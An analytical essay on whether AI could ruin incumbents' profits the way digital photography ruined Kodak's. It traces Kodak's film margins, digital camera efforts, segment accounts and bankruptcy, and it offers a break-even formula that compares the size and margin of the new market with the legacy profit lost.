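# Does AI repeat Kodak's experience with digital cameras? How to judge when a new technology destroys an incumbent's profit

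## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Eastman Kodak dominated film photography for about a century. On 19 January 2012 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under US law lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Dobbin (2012), in *Former trailblazer Kodak files for Chapter 11*, blamed Japanese competition from the 1980s on and then the move to digital technology, which Kodak had pioneered but could not turn to its advantage.

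People remained interested in photographs. Evans's *How many pictures?* repeats Kodak's count of about 80 billion photos taken by consumers in 1999, at the peak of the film-camera industry. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) estimates 2.1 trillion for 2025, about 26 times as many, with smartphones taking well over 90% of them. The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken* reports a forecast that the yearly total will pass 2.5 trillion by 2029.

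The modern figures are rough because nobody counts the pictures on people's phones. Evans used figures that Facebook, WhatsApp and Snapchat had published to estimate that people would share at least 2 trillion photographs in 2015. PetaPixel's source gives about the same number for all the pictures people took ten years later. Still, all these estimates imply that the number has grown at least twentyfold since the days of film.

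Kodak went bankrupt while photography boomed, and commentators now apply its story to AI. Barchart reported that Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked whether Google could be the next Kodak. Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, also likened Google's parent company, Alphabet, to Kodak, saying that a technology it had created threatened it. But Galloway also thinks that moving slowly on digital may have been Kodak's best decision at the time, since the poor digital cameras of the 1990s would have hurt its margins and its reputation for quality. If so, a lack of foresight was not Kodak's main problem. A firm can foresee a new technology, or even invent it, and still have no way to earn as much from it as it earned before.

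### Three questions that the comparison runs together

Whether AI puts a firm in Kodak's position depends on three things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Does the market grow?
2. Does the incumbent's total profit grow, after subtracting what it loses on its older business?
3. When does the new profit replace the old?

Photography shows how much the answer can depend on whether one counts pictures or household spending on film and processing. Varian (2017), in *Measurement Challenges in High Tech*, put the number of photographs at 80 billion in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2015, while the price of taking one fell from 50 cents to nothing. Over nearly the same years, the average US household's yearly spending on film and processing fell by about nine-tenths, from $52.83 to $5.40. The share of US households that reported buying film fell from 24% in 2000 to 0.4% in 2014.

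Counting sales of the new product instead of the old one doesn't help much either. Manufacturers sold 121 million digital cameras in 2010 but only 8 million in 2023, because smartphones had come to include cameras (Brynjolfsson 2025, *GDP-B*). A firm that had switched from film to digital cameras in time would again have depended on a technology that was being replaced.

A firm with otherwise sound prospects can fail because of timing. Suppose its old profit disappears in five years and the new business needs fifteen to match it. The firm may end up richer than it started, provided it can pay wages, pensions and lenders during the ten years between. In the announcement reprinted by Packaging Impressions as *Eastman Kodak Files for Chapter 11 Reorganization* (2012), Kodak said it was filing to raise liquidity (the cash a firm has at hand) and settle liabilities left over from the past.

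### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | A firm that already earns most of its profit from the older technology | Kodak, when digital cameras arrived |
| Legacy profit | The profit an incumbent earns from the older technology | Kodak's profit on film and photographic paper |
| Gross margin | Revenue minus the direct cost of what a firm sells, as a share of revenue | A camera that sells for $200 and costs $150 to make has a gross margin of 25% |
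| Operating margin | Profit after research, selling and administrative costs but before interest and tax, as a share of revenue | If those costs come to $40 for the same camera, $10 remains, an operating margin of 5% |
| Profit pool | The total profit of all firms selling in a market | The combined profit of every camera maker |
| Substitute | A product whose wider use reduces demand for another product | The smartphone, for the digital camera |
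| Complement | A product whose wider use raises demand for another product | The film camera, for film |
| Cannibalization | Sales of a firm's new product that replace sales of its own old product | A Kodak customer buys a Kodak digital camera and stops buying Kodak film |

Margins matter because a firm can keep all its revenue and still lose its profit. For example, a firm that sells $100 of film at a gross margin of 60% and spends $40 on research, selling and administration makes an operating profit of $20. If it replaces that film with $100 of cameras at a gross margin of 25% and its other costs stay the same, it makes an operating loss of $15.

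Film had a high margin and an unusually strong complement. Experts at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), in Kodak's home city, pointed out that every picture used a piece of high-margin film and then one or two pieces of high-margin paper. Kodak's profit therefore rose almost automatically when people took more pictures. The digital camera broke this link because its owner could take a thousand more pictures without buying anything else.

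A profit pool is the total profit earned by all the firms in a market, so it can grow while an incumbent's profit shrinks. The consultancy BCG expects AI to enlarge the profit pools of some sectors, shrink those of others, and shift value between incumbents and challengers within each sector. Only a firm's own accounts can show which of these changes is affecting it.

"Incumbent" is also a relative term. In his study of disk drives, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School classed a firm as established if it already used the older technology in its products when the new one appeared, so a firm could be an entrant at one change and established at the next. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, is a newcomer when the older technology is Intel's server processor, but the incumbent when the new technology is a cheaper way of running AI.

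### Two meanings of zero-sum

In game theory, a situation is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Digital photography was not zero-sum in this strict sense.

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, uses the move from chemical to digital photography as an example of a "transition good", one where measured output falls while consumers gain. His other example is Wikipedia replacing the printed encyclopedia. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to buyers minus what they pay, and producer surplus is what sellers receive minus their costs. When the price drops to zero, the sellers' original surplus, B, passes to buyers. Buyers also gain a further amount, C, from the extra units they now use, so society as a whole is better off by C.

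Varian's figures allow a rough estimate of both. In 2000 people paid about $40 billion for 80 billion photographs. If the additional pictures taken in 2015 were worth nothing, consumers gained only that $40 billion. If each was worth the old price of 50 cents, they gained $0.8 trillion. The actual gain must lie between these figures, and if demand rose steadily as the price fell, C alone comes to about $380 billion a year. These bounds are loose because the $40 billion was the industry's revenue, which was larger than its profit, and because the estimate treats phone pictures as free, although the phone itself costs money. Even after correcting for both, customers gained more than the film industry lost.

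None of that gain reached Kodak's accounts, so a narrower meaning is more useful for judging a single firm. A technology is **zero-sum for an incumbent** when the incumbent loses at least as much legacy profit as it earns from the technology, however large the market grows. This definition excludes customers' savings and rivals' earnings, so a technology that ruins the incumbent can still greatly benefit the public. It also includes net losses, as when a firm makes $4 on a new product but loses $6 on the old one, leaving it $2 worse off.

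The last clause of the definition is demanding because it requires that growth itself would not rescue the firm. A bad year or a clumsy launch is not enough to make a technology zero-sum for a firm. Whether growth would rescue the firm depends on margins, complements and what rivals would do anyway.

### What "disruptive" means, and what it leaves open

Much of the talk about AI and established firms uses the word "disruption", which has a narrower meaning in business research than in everyday use. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) divides new technologies into two kinds. Sustaining technologies improve established products in the ways that mainstream customers already value, and they may be radical and expensive. Disruptive technologies are "innovations that result in worse product performance, at least in the near-term". They are typically cheaper, simpler, smaller or more convenient,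 which appeals to a few customers at the edge of the market, often new ones. The technologies then improve until mainstream customers find them good enough.

Christensen's evidence came from disk drives. In 1981 the makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business computers of the time, used 8-inch drives that held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte and took over five times as long to find data. It was inferior by minicomputer makers' standards, but it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the desktop computers then coming onto the market. *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory* (Konno, 2026) cites a count from a later edition of Christensen's book, in which 111 of 116 new disk-drive technologies were sustaining and established firms led in all 111. The other five were disruptive,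 and no leading firm kept its position after them.

Christensen did not think the incumbents that lost were badly managed. Disruptive products generally offer lower margins and sell at first in small markets, and the incumbent's best customers do not want them. So not investing in them makes financial sense, at least until it is too late to reverse the decision.

Everyday usage is much looser than this. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) complained that writers apply the word whenever newcomers shake up an industry and established firms stumble. They argued that Uber, the ride-hailing company, was not disrupting the taxi business, because it started in San Francisco, a city with plenty of taxis, and offered an arguably better service to people who already hired rides. Konno, who read 149 documents on the theory, partly blames Christensen himself,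 who objected to the use of his term for "any new threat" but never defined it rigorously.

Calling a technology "disruptive" tells us only a limited amount about what it will do to an incumbent's profit. Christensen's definition describes how a product performs and which customers adopt it first. Uber took business from taxis without meeting that definition, and Christensen and colleagues stress that many products that do meet it fail. The theory is useful in one respect, because it shows that the new product may earn a lower margin than the old one. We need the company's accounts to work out how much lower the margin is and how many sales it affects.

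### The AI-driven shift and the four cases

The AI-driven shift consists of two changes. First, spending on computing is moving to data centres full of accelerators, chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, put worldwide server revenue at a record $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 52% more than a year earlier. GPU servers brought in just over half of it. For the whole year, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts a 54% rise in revenue on only about 12% more machines, so most of the growth comes from more expensive servers. Second, AI systems answer questions and perform tasks that used to require another product, such as a search engine, a database subscription or a piece of office software.

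Axios' *What Intel's comeback says about the AI transition* (2026) sorts the industry into hardware makers, which are winning, and software and services firms, which are suffering. That is too coarse to settle the Kodak question, because two firms in the same industry can have quite different legacy profits to lose. Four cases allow a closer look:

- **Intel**, whose processors, with those of its rival AMD, ran most servers before accelerators took over the spending, and which may or may not share in the demand for AI hardware.
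- **Nvidia**, which sells the accelerators and has to reckon with AI computing becoming cheaper.
- **Google Search**, which earns its money from advertisements around search results, while AI can answer the query directly.
- **Software and information firms**, which charge for programs and data that AI may be able to replace.

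## What digital photography did to Kodak's profits

### Cheap cameras and profitable film

George Eastman, Kodak's founder, sold cameras mainly to sell film. He quickly brought out cheaper models. The first Kodak camera cost $25 in 1888, and by 1900 the company had one for $1 (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*). Eastman estimated that a camera would use at least twenty rolls of film in its lifetime, and thought Kodak should earn at least as much from those rolls as from the camera. Business writers later named this the razor-and-blade model, after Gillette's razors.

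Film was very profitable for Kodak. Kamal Munir, a business scholar at the University of Cambridge, said in 2012 that Kodak had controlled almost 70% of the US film market and that its gross margin on film had been close to 70%.

Margins like this normally attract competitors, but very few companies could make colour film. *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016) describes how a Kodak factory made it. Machines coated a 60-inch-wide plastic sheet with up to 24 layers of chemicals, each at a precise thickness, while the sheet moved at 300 feet per minute. Workers then had to splice, cut and package the film in the dark. Only Fujifilm of Japan and the European firm Agfa-Gevaert had the expertise and volume to challenge Kodak seriously.

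Shops also had a reason to favour film. Customers came in three times for each roll, to buy it, drop it off for developing and collect the prints, and they often bought something else on each visit. Shih writes that photofinishing (developing and printing customers' pictures) was among the top two or three sources of profit for many retailers. Kodak therefore had a product that customers kept buying, rivals could hardly copy and shops wanted to sell.

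### The digital effort, 1975 to 2005

Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, completed the prototype of the first portable digital camera in 1975. It used a charge-coupled device, a light-sensitive chip that Bell Labs had developed six years earlier. Sasson and his manager presented the camera to senior management several times and obtained a patent, but Kodak did not sell it. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, managers thought the camera would cost too much, that its pictures were too coarse, and that customers did not want to look at photographs on a television.

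Kodak kept developing the technology anyway. A group of 22 researchers it had set up in 1972 to build electronic sensors had a working device by 1979. In 1986 the company built the first sensor with more than a million pixels, the dots that make up a digital image. That sensor had 1.4 million, while the electronic cameras Canon and Sony were then selling recorded fewer than 400,000.

The first customers for digital cameras were laboratories, factories and news photographers. In 1991 Kodak launched the DCS, the first digital single-lens reflex camera that anyone could buy. It combined a Nikon body with Kodak's electronics and cost between $20,000 and $25,000. Kodak sold 974 of them by 1994, for roughly $20 million in revenue over four years.

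Kodak managers preferred to sell ordinary customers products that combined film with digital technology. The best known was the Photo CD of 1992. A customer took pictures on film, and the photo shop returned the developed film with a disc of up to 100 images. Each image had about 18 megapixels (million pixels), far sharper than a consumer digital camera could produce. The Photo CD also kept people buying film. Of these hybrid products, only the picture kiosks that Kodak installed in shops made a profit.

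Kodak made a cheaper digital camera in 1994, the QuickTake 100, which carried Apple's name. Apple sold 80,000 in the first year, about eight times as many digital cameras as all manufacturers had sold before then. But worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999 and did not pass those of film cameras until 2002. Kodak led the US digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, about thirty years after Sasson's prototype.

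By that time the technology gave its leader little protection. Digital cameras are modular: a manufacturer can assemble them from standard parts that other companies make. Shih says that a good engineer could buy all the parts and build a camera without much specialized experience. Vinokurova and Kapoor add that newcomers could license the main technologies and hire contract manufacturers to assemble the cameras. Many did, and they competed on price.

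Kodak could not easily regain an advantage by making the parts. Image sensors are semiconductors, and a chip maker can spread the cost of its factories and research over processors, communications chips and many other products. Kodak had invented the colour filter used in almost every colour sensor today, but it had no comparable business over which to spread the cost of making sensors. Sony could spread that cost because it already needed sensors for its video recorders. But being an electronics company was not enough to protect profits. Shih points out that Sony lost its lead in televisions when standard flat panels and chips made a good set easy to design.

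### What the accounts show

The table gives Kodak's results in millions of dollars. Film includes cinema film and photographic paper. Consumer digital includes cameras, kiosks, online services and income from digital patents. Profit means each segment's earnings before restructuring costs, interest and tax.

| Year | Total sales | Film sales | Film profit | Consumer digital sales | Consumer digital profit or loss |
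|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 13,517 | 7,051 | 854 | 2,366 | −189 |
| 2005 | 14,268 | 5,325 | 540 | 3,215 | −131 |
| 2006 | 13,274 | 4,156 | 358 | 2,920 | 1 |
| 2008 | 9,416 | 2,987 | 196 | 3,088 | −177 |
| 2009 | 7,606 | 2,257 | 159 | 2,619 | 35 |
| 2010 | 7,187 | 1,767 | 64 | 2,739 | 331 |

The table leaves out 2007 because Kodak reorganized its segments and sold its medical imaging business that year. The sale removed about $2.5 billion of yearly revenue, so the fall in total sales between 2006 and 2008 overstates the damage from digital photography. The later consumer digital figures also include inkjet printers, whose development costs Kodak had previously reported elsewhere.

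Between 2004 and 2006, Kodak's yearly profit from film fell by $496 million. Its yearly result in consumer digital improved by $190 million, which was only enough to break even. Kodak thus recovered about 38 cents in consumer digital for each dollar of profit it lost in film, while it led the US camera market.

If Kodak's digital photography business broke even in 2003, as is usually stated, the losses of 2004 and 2005 show that the result did not last, at least for the consumer segment as Kodak later defined it. Vinokurova and Kapoor take the 2003 date from a conference call Kodak held with investors in October of that year.

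In its annual report for 2006, Kodak highlighted a broader measure, "digital earnings", which had risen to $343 million, nearly five times the figure for 2005. But the consumer digital segment made only $1 million that year, so almost all of the $343 million must have come from other digital products, such as those for commercial printers and hospitals. Some of the growth also came from a $3 billion programme of investments and acquisitions, which included the purchase of two large suppliers to the printing trade.

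The profit of $331 million in 2010 looks much better, but it depended on patents. Kodak's annual report for that year lists revenue from one-off licences of $227 million in 2008, $435 million in 2009 and $838 million in 2010, all within consumer digital. Licences cost little to supply once a company owns the patents, so a rough estimate is that without them the segment would have lost $400 million in each of the first two years and $500 million in the third. Some of the loss came from launching inkjet printers, but the camera business still looks unhealthy.

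Antonio Perez, Kodak's chief executive, nevertheless called 2010 "our best digital earnings performance ever", according to the trade publication PIworld. But the income was irregular. PIworld also reported that consumer digital earned $380 million in the last quarter of 2009, when Kodak signed a large patent licence, and lost $57 million in the same quarter of 2010. The patents were a return on decades of research, but Kodak could not count on signing such licences every year. It sold the digital imaging patents in February 2013, during its bankruptcy, in a deal that raised about $530 million.

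Even with the patents, consumer digital and film together earned $395 million in 2010, down from $665 million in 2004. By then consumer digital was more profitable than film, largely because film had so little profit left.

### Why a smaller film business cost so much to run

Kodak's film sales fell by three-quarters between 2004 and 2010, and its film profit fell by more than nine-tenths. The segment earned 12 cents on each dollar of sales in 2004 and less than 4 cents in 2010. Profit fell faster than sales mostly because some costs did not fall along with sales.

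Suppose a film factory has fixed costs of $100 million a year. Those costs add $1 to the cost of each roll if the factory makes 100 million rolls, but $4 if it makes 25 million. The company can raise its price to cover the difference, but then more customers switch to digital cameras and the cost per roll rises again, a cycle Shih calls a death spiral.

Film spoils with age, which made the problem worse because Kodak could not make several years' supply at once. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below a single production batch. Making a shorter batch would have wasted more time and material on setup. Smaller machines would have solved that problem, but Kodak could not justify buying new equipment for a product that was disappearing. It could stop making the less popular films, but professional photographers who lost a favourite film often went digital, which left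 the factory's costs spread over even fewer rolls.

For a time, cinemas kept Kodak's factories busy because each film shown in a theatre needed its own print. Shih says this work covered a huge proportion of the company's factory overhead. When theatres moved to digital projectors, Kodak could not cut its costs fast enough.

Kodak also got less help from retailers. As film sales fell, they gave film's shelf space to other goods. They also lost much of the photofinishing income that had kept them loyal to Kodak, and many were just as happy to buy chemicals and paper from Fujifilm for the remaining printing.

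Closing factories and dismissing workers was also expensive. In January 2004 Kodak planned to cut 12,000 to 15,000 jobs at a cost of $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. By late 2007 it expected to cut 27,000 to 28,000 jobs, at an estimated cost of $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion. From 2004 to 2006 Kodak recorded $2.8 billion in restructuring and related costs for the whole company, while film earned less than $1.8 billion. Some of the $2.8 billion was a reduction in the recorded value of buildings and machines that Kodak had paid for long before, so not all of it was cash spent in those years. Even so, these costs mean that the film segment's profit in the table overstates what Kodak had available to spend on something new.

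The film business was also exposed to the price of silver, which film requires. Silver rose 39% in the last three months of 2010. Kodak cited that increase and the continuing loss of customers to digital when it wrote off $626 million of goodwill in its film business. Goodwill is the accounting asset a company records when it buys a business for more than the value of that business's other assets.

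### Inkjet printers and smartphones

Kodak's managers knew that cameras alone would not replace the profits from film, so they looked for another product that customers would have to keep buying. Printer ink seemed ideal. In 2000 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers had described ink cartridges as one of the few products with margins comparable to film's, and expected people to print many of their digital pictures at home. Perez, who became chief executive in 2005, had run the inkjet business at Hewlett-Packard (HP).

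Kodak launched its consumer inkjet printers in 2007. Kodak (2008) reported that it had beaten its goal of selling 500,000 in the first year. Revenue from consumer printers and ink was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2011, when it rose 44%, according to Kodak (2011).

But Kodak was now the newcomer. HP, Canon and Epson already had the customers and the shelf space. Kodak tried to win those customers over by promising to halve the cost of printing, which meant giving up part of the margin that had made ink attractive. A printer business also needs years of spending on machines and advertising before enough people own the printers to buy much ink. Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that paying both to build this business and to close down film left Kodak severely short of cash. Kodak stopped making consumer printers after it filed for bankruptcy.

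Apple introduced the iPhone the same year Kodak launched its printers. Smartphones with good cameras and large screens eventually hurt Kodak in two ways, because their owners no longer needed a separate camera or paper prints to show friends. Munir thinks that the meaning of photography also changed, from preserving memories to sharing experiences, and that Kodak could not adapt.

Shih writes that smartphones wiped out Kodak's leading position in digital cameras soon after his division had built it. The timing does not fit that explanation very well. The best long series on camera shipments comes from the Camera & Imaging Products Association (CIPA), a Japanese trade body. It counts the cameras its members ship to retailers, so it omits some manufacturers and does not track prices, but it shows when demand collapsed.

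Shipments were still at 115 million in 2011, only slightly below their 2010 peak, according to PetaPixel's *Digital Camera Shipments Increased Last Year* (2025). The largest fall on record, more than 35 million cameras, came between 2012 and 2013, after Kodak's bankruptcy filing. PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years* (2026) reports that shipments were 24.98 million in 2017 and recovered slightly to 9.44 million in 2025 after the low of 2023.

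Shipments of cameras with built-in lenses, the kind casual photographers bought, fell the most. Statista's *Camera Industry* puts them at almost 109 million in 2010 and 1.7 million in 2023.

Kodak was losing money on consumer digital products while the number of cameras sold was still rising towards its peak. Its consumer digital sales fell by 9% in 2006, the year before the iPhone was released. Smartphones would probably have destroyed Kodak's camera business if that business had survived, and they may well have reduced demand for its printers before 2012. But they cannot explain why Kodak earned so little from a market that had grown more than a hundredfold since 1999.

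In 2011 Kodak's patent income dried up. Its quarterly accounts show a net loss of $647 million for the first nine months, compared with $92 million in the same period of 2010. Its cash fell from more than $1.6 billion at the start of the year to $862 million at the end of September, and it filed for bankruptcy less than four months later.

### Did Kodak hide the camera to protect film?

Kodak patented Sasson's 1975 digital camera, and the patent, issued in 1978, was public. This contradicts the popular story that Kodak hid the camera so that people would go on buying film. Kodak did have a motive to hide it, because an incumbent gains less than a newcomer from a product that replaces profit the incumbent already has. Economists call this the replacement effect.

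Sony's experience also supports the reasons Kodak's managers gave for not selling the camera, because Sony had no film business to protect. Sony demonstrated an electronic camera called the Mavica in August 1981 and hoped to sell it for about $660. It recorded 279,300 pixels, whereas a frame of 35mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million. Poor image quality, high costs and negotiations over a common disk format delayed the product for six years. When the Mavica reached American shops in 1987, it cost $4,000 and recorded 380,000 pixels.

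Film cameras at the time were cheap and took good pictures. In the early 1980s, a Kodak executive estimated that 80% of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and that they took pictures as good as a digital camera with more than 2 million pixels would. A consumer version of Sasson's camera would have found few buyers in 1975, whether or not Kodak wanted to protect its film business.

The accusation is more plausible for the 1990s and early 2000s. Munir, who visited Kodak's headquarters in about 2002, says the digital staff "were always under pressure" from their film colleagues "because they were seen to be cannibalising sales" of more lucrative products. He thinks Kodak should have separated the digital business completely. The Photo CD also fits the accusation, since Vinokurova and Kapoor say Kodak hoped the disc's sharp images would make rivals' digital cameras unacceptable to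 customers.

Shih calls the criticism overblown. He says Kodak set up a separate digital division in the mid-1990s, free of the film business's factories and habits, and that management constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. Executives avoided discussing the decline in public because they feared shops would give film less space, and outsiders mistook their silence for ignorance.

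Shih ran the digital division from 1997 to 2003, so he is defending his own work. But he also reports infighting, caused by film managers who felt entitled to jobs in the new business or wanted to control how it sold its products. He admits that management did not fully understand how badly digital photography would hurt printing. Shih and Munir agree that the film and digital sides of the company were in conflict, but disagree about how much it mattered. The digital division's rise to first place in the US market supports Shih on that point, since it would have been difficult if film managers had been holding the division back.

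Vinokurova and Kapoor have less at stake. They worked from annual reports, company archives, press coverage and stock market analysts' notes, although former Kodak engineers, including Sasson, helped them find documents. They think fear of cannibalization probably influenced some decisions but cannot be the sole explanation, because Kodak spent so much on alternatives to film.

Ty Govatos, an analyst, complained in 1992 that electronic photography had been costing Kodak $200 million to $400 million a year in operating losses, as part of what he called a "10-year panic". Govatos was a critic and his range is wide, but even $200 million a year is a lot to spend on a technology that a company wants to suppress. Investors at the time worried that Kodak was spending too much on digital photography, whereas the popular complaint is that it spent too little.

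Kodak also tried to earn more outside photography. It introduced an office copier in 1975, the year of Sasson's prototype, and by 1978 it had more than half of the market for high-volume machines. Xerox, the market leader, then reorganized to respond. It had a far larger sales force and spent almost as much on copier research as Kodak spent on all its research. Kodak's share fell below 20% by 1984. The copier division lost $360 million in 1989, and Kodak sold its copier sales and service business in 1996 for $688 million.

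Kodak made its largest bet on medicines, buying the drug company Sterling in 1988 for $5.1 billion, 62% more than Sterling's stock market value before the bidding began. Kodak hoped Sterling could turn some of the 500,000 chemical compounds from Kodak's film research into drugs. By 1991 the health division, which included Sterling, produced about a quarter of Kodak's earnings. But Kodak had borrowed to buy Sterling, raising its debt from 35% of its capital to more than half, and the interest payments left too little money for drug research.

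Kodak sold the Sterling businesses in 1994 for about $6.2 billion in total. That was more than it had paid for them, before allowing for inflation, interest and the money it had since invested, so the purchase was hardly the pure waste that some critics describe. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, explained that Kodak sold them because it had three great businesses that all needed capital, and only film generated much cash. He chose to concentrate on photography, while Fujifilm went on to apply its knowledge of film chemistry to other products.

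With hindsight this looks like the wrong choice, but Kodak was not trying to keep digital photography from the public. It could have moved faster by sacrificing film, but Shih estimates that this would have cost it billions of dollars in profit. In return, it would have had a larger share of the camera market, where price competition made sustained profits difficult for everyone, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor. The internal conflicts may have lost Kodak some sales, but they did not create the gap between what film earned and what cameras could earn.

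### What another case must share with Kodak's

Inventing the new technology is not an essential part of the comparison, since it did little to raise what Kodak could earn from cameras. Nor is a failure of foresight. An incumbent repeats Kodak's experience if:

1. It earns most of its profit from a high-margin product that customers buy again and again, and the new technology allows them to stop buying it.
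2. Competitors can buy or license the main parts of the new product, so that even the market leader earns a low margin.
3. The skills and equipment that kept rivals out of the old business are of little use in the new one.
4. The costs of the old business fall more slowly than its sales.
5. The company runs short of cash before it finds another business that can replace the lost profit.

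## Measuring market growth and the incumbent's profit separately

### Choosing the baseline

A technology's effect on an incumbent's profit is the difference between what the firm earned and what it would have earned if the technology had never arrived. Profit in the last good year before the change is only a rough estimate of the latter, because the old business might have grown or shrunk anyway.

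For example, the average US household's yearly spending on film and processing fell by about $47 between 2000 and 2014. But Varian's figures also show this spending rising by about 1.5% a year during the 1990s, from $45.48. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached about $65 by 2014, about $60 more than households actually spent. That $60 is a better measure of the loss than $47 because it compares actual spending with what households might have spent without digital cameras. It is still a guess, since nobody can observe a 2014 without them.

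Whether the firm should sell the new product is a different question. Rivals will sell it in any case, so managers should compare the profit from joining them with the profit from staying out. Some invented figures show how far apart the two answers can be:

| Situation | Film profit | Digital profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells digital cameras | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only rivals sell them | 20 | 0 | 20 |
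| Rivals and the incumbent sell them | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The technology reduced this firm's profit by 35, from 60 to 25. Selling digital cameras was still the right decision, because staying out would have left it with a profit of 20. A firm can therefore make the best available choice at every step and still end up with much less profit than it had before.

### How large the new market must be

Let L be the legacy revenue the incumbent loses because of the technology, and N the revenue of all sellers in the new market. The incumbent has a share s of the new market. It earned a margin m_old on the lost sales and earns m_new on its sales in the new market.

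The incumbent loses L × m_old and gains s × N × m_new. It comes out ahead if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by L × m_old, and writing G for N / L, gives the condition:

**s × G × (m_new / m_old) > 1**

Suppose an incumbent has film revenue of 100 at a 60% margin, for a profit of 60, and digital cameras then eliminate all of that revenue. The digital market is three times as large, at 300, but its margin is 10%, so all the sellers together earn 30. Even if the incumbent captured the whole digital market, it would earn half its former profit. In the formula, this is 1 × 3 × (10/60) = 0.5.

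With a more realistic share of 20%, the incumbent would need a digital market 30 times as large as the revenue it lost. Sales in that market would total 3,000. The incumbent would make 600 of those sales and keep 60 as profit, the same amount it used to earn from film.

The next table gives the value of G at which an incumbent breaks even.

| Share of the new market | New margin one-sixth of the old | New margin half the old | Equal margins |
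|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | 120 | 40 | 20 |

The two margins must be of the same kind, since comparing a gross margin with an operating margin would make the result meaningless. Ideally, each should measure how much profit changes when sales change. Average margins can understate the damage when the old business's costs do not fall with its sales. Kodak's film business had an operating margin of 12% in 2004, but over the next six years its profit fell by about 15 cents for each dollar of lost sales.

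If the incumbent's share and new margin are positive and stay fixed, a large enough market will satisfy the condition. Showing that a technology is zero-sum for an incumbent therefore requires evidence that the new margin is zero or negative, or that the share or margin shrinks as the market grows. Either can easily shrink, because a growing market attracts more sellers. Falling prices may raise total spending (the Jevons paradox) and still leave each seller with less profit.

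### Estimating how many old sales the new product displaces

L is usually the hardest number to find. Sales of the new product are a poor measure of it, because some buyers would never have bought the old product and others keep using both.

In *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James summarize their *Journal of Marketing* study, in which they divide the people who adopt a new technology into four groups.

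| Group | What they do | Effect on the old product |
|---|---|---|
| Leapfroggers | Adopt the new product, though they would never have adopted the old one | None |
| Switchers | Give up the old product for the new one | Loses existing customers |
| Opportunists | Adopt the new product instead of the old one they would otherwise have bought | Loses future customers |
| Dual users | Use both | Keeps customers, who may use it less |

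Opportunists are easy to overlook because they never appear in the incumbent's sales records. They seem to correspond to the "doubtful leapfroggers" of an earlier working paper, *Customer Segmentation, Leapfrogging, Switching, and Cannibalization* (2018), who had put off buying the old product. In that paper the three researchers set out a model that estimates the sizes of such groups from yearly totals. In simplified notation, its two main equations are:

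- users of the old product = m₁ × F₁ × (1 − F₁₂)
- users of the new product = F₂ × (m₂ + m₁ × F₁)

Here m₁ is the number of people who would eventually have adopted the old product if the new one had never appeared. F₁ is the fraction of them who would have done so by a given year, so m₁ × F₁ is the baseline. F₁₂ is the fraction of that baseline that the old product has lost, called disengagement. m₂ is the number of extra people whom only the new product can attract, and F₂ is the fraction of all the new product's potential users who have adopted it so far. Each F rises along a curve whose shape depends on how many people adopt independently and how many imitate others.

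Suppose 80 million households would have used film by a certain year, but 60% of them, or 48 million, have given it up. Suppose also that digital cameras could attract another 40 million households that would never have used film, and that 70% of all 120 million have adopted them. Of these 84 million digital households, 48 million gave up film, 8 million use both and 28 million would never have used film. An analyst who counted all 84 million as lost film customers would overstate the loss by 75%.

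Earlier models assumed that people abandon the old technology exactly as fast as they adopt the new one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues dropped that assumption because many people use both, such as families with a landline and a mobile phone. They tested their model on seven pairs of technologies across 105 countries, with data from as early as 1947, and found that it fitted better than the older ones. They conclude that new technologies often bring down dominant firms, but sometimes do so slowly or not at all. Early in a new technology's life, the largest group in developing countries is leapfroggers, who skip the old technology, while in developed countries it is dual users.

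Palmquist's *Riding out the wave of disruption* quotes their judgement that leapfroggers are "an opportunity loss for incumbents, but switchers are a real loss". This is true of an incumbent that could have sold the new product and did not. But compared with a world without the technology, leapfroggers cost the incumbent nothing, since they would never have bought film. They therefore belong in N, the new market, not in L.

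The method has two weaknesses. It estimates m₁ by projecting the old product's growth curve, so the baseline is unreliable if the new product arrived before that curve had taken shape. Also, much of the data covers what people own, which can differ greatly from what they buy. PetaPixel's *The Rise and Crash of the Camera Industry in One Chart* (2024) reports a Japanese government survey in which 48.6% of households still owned a digital camera, long after shipments had collapsed. Many of those households presumably also had a phone and would count as dual users, but the manufacturer earns nothing more from a camera that sits unused. The problem would be worse for film, where nearly all the profit came from use. For a firm that sells something people use up, it is better to define the four groups by what people buy.

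### Where the money in photography went

The number of photographs taken is a good measure of growth, at least for the film era. Varian (2016), in *Intelligent Technology*, points out that only three companies made film in 2000, so the total of 80 billion photographs was easy to estimate.

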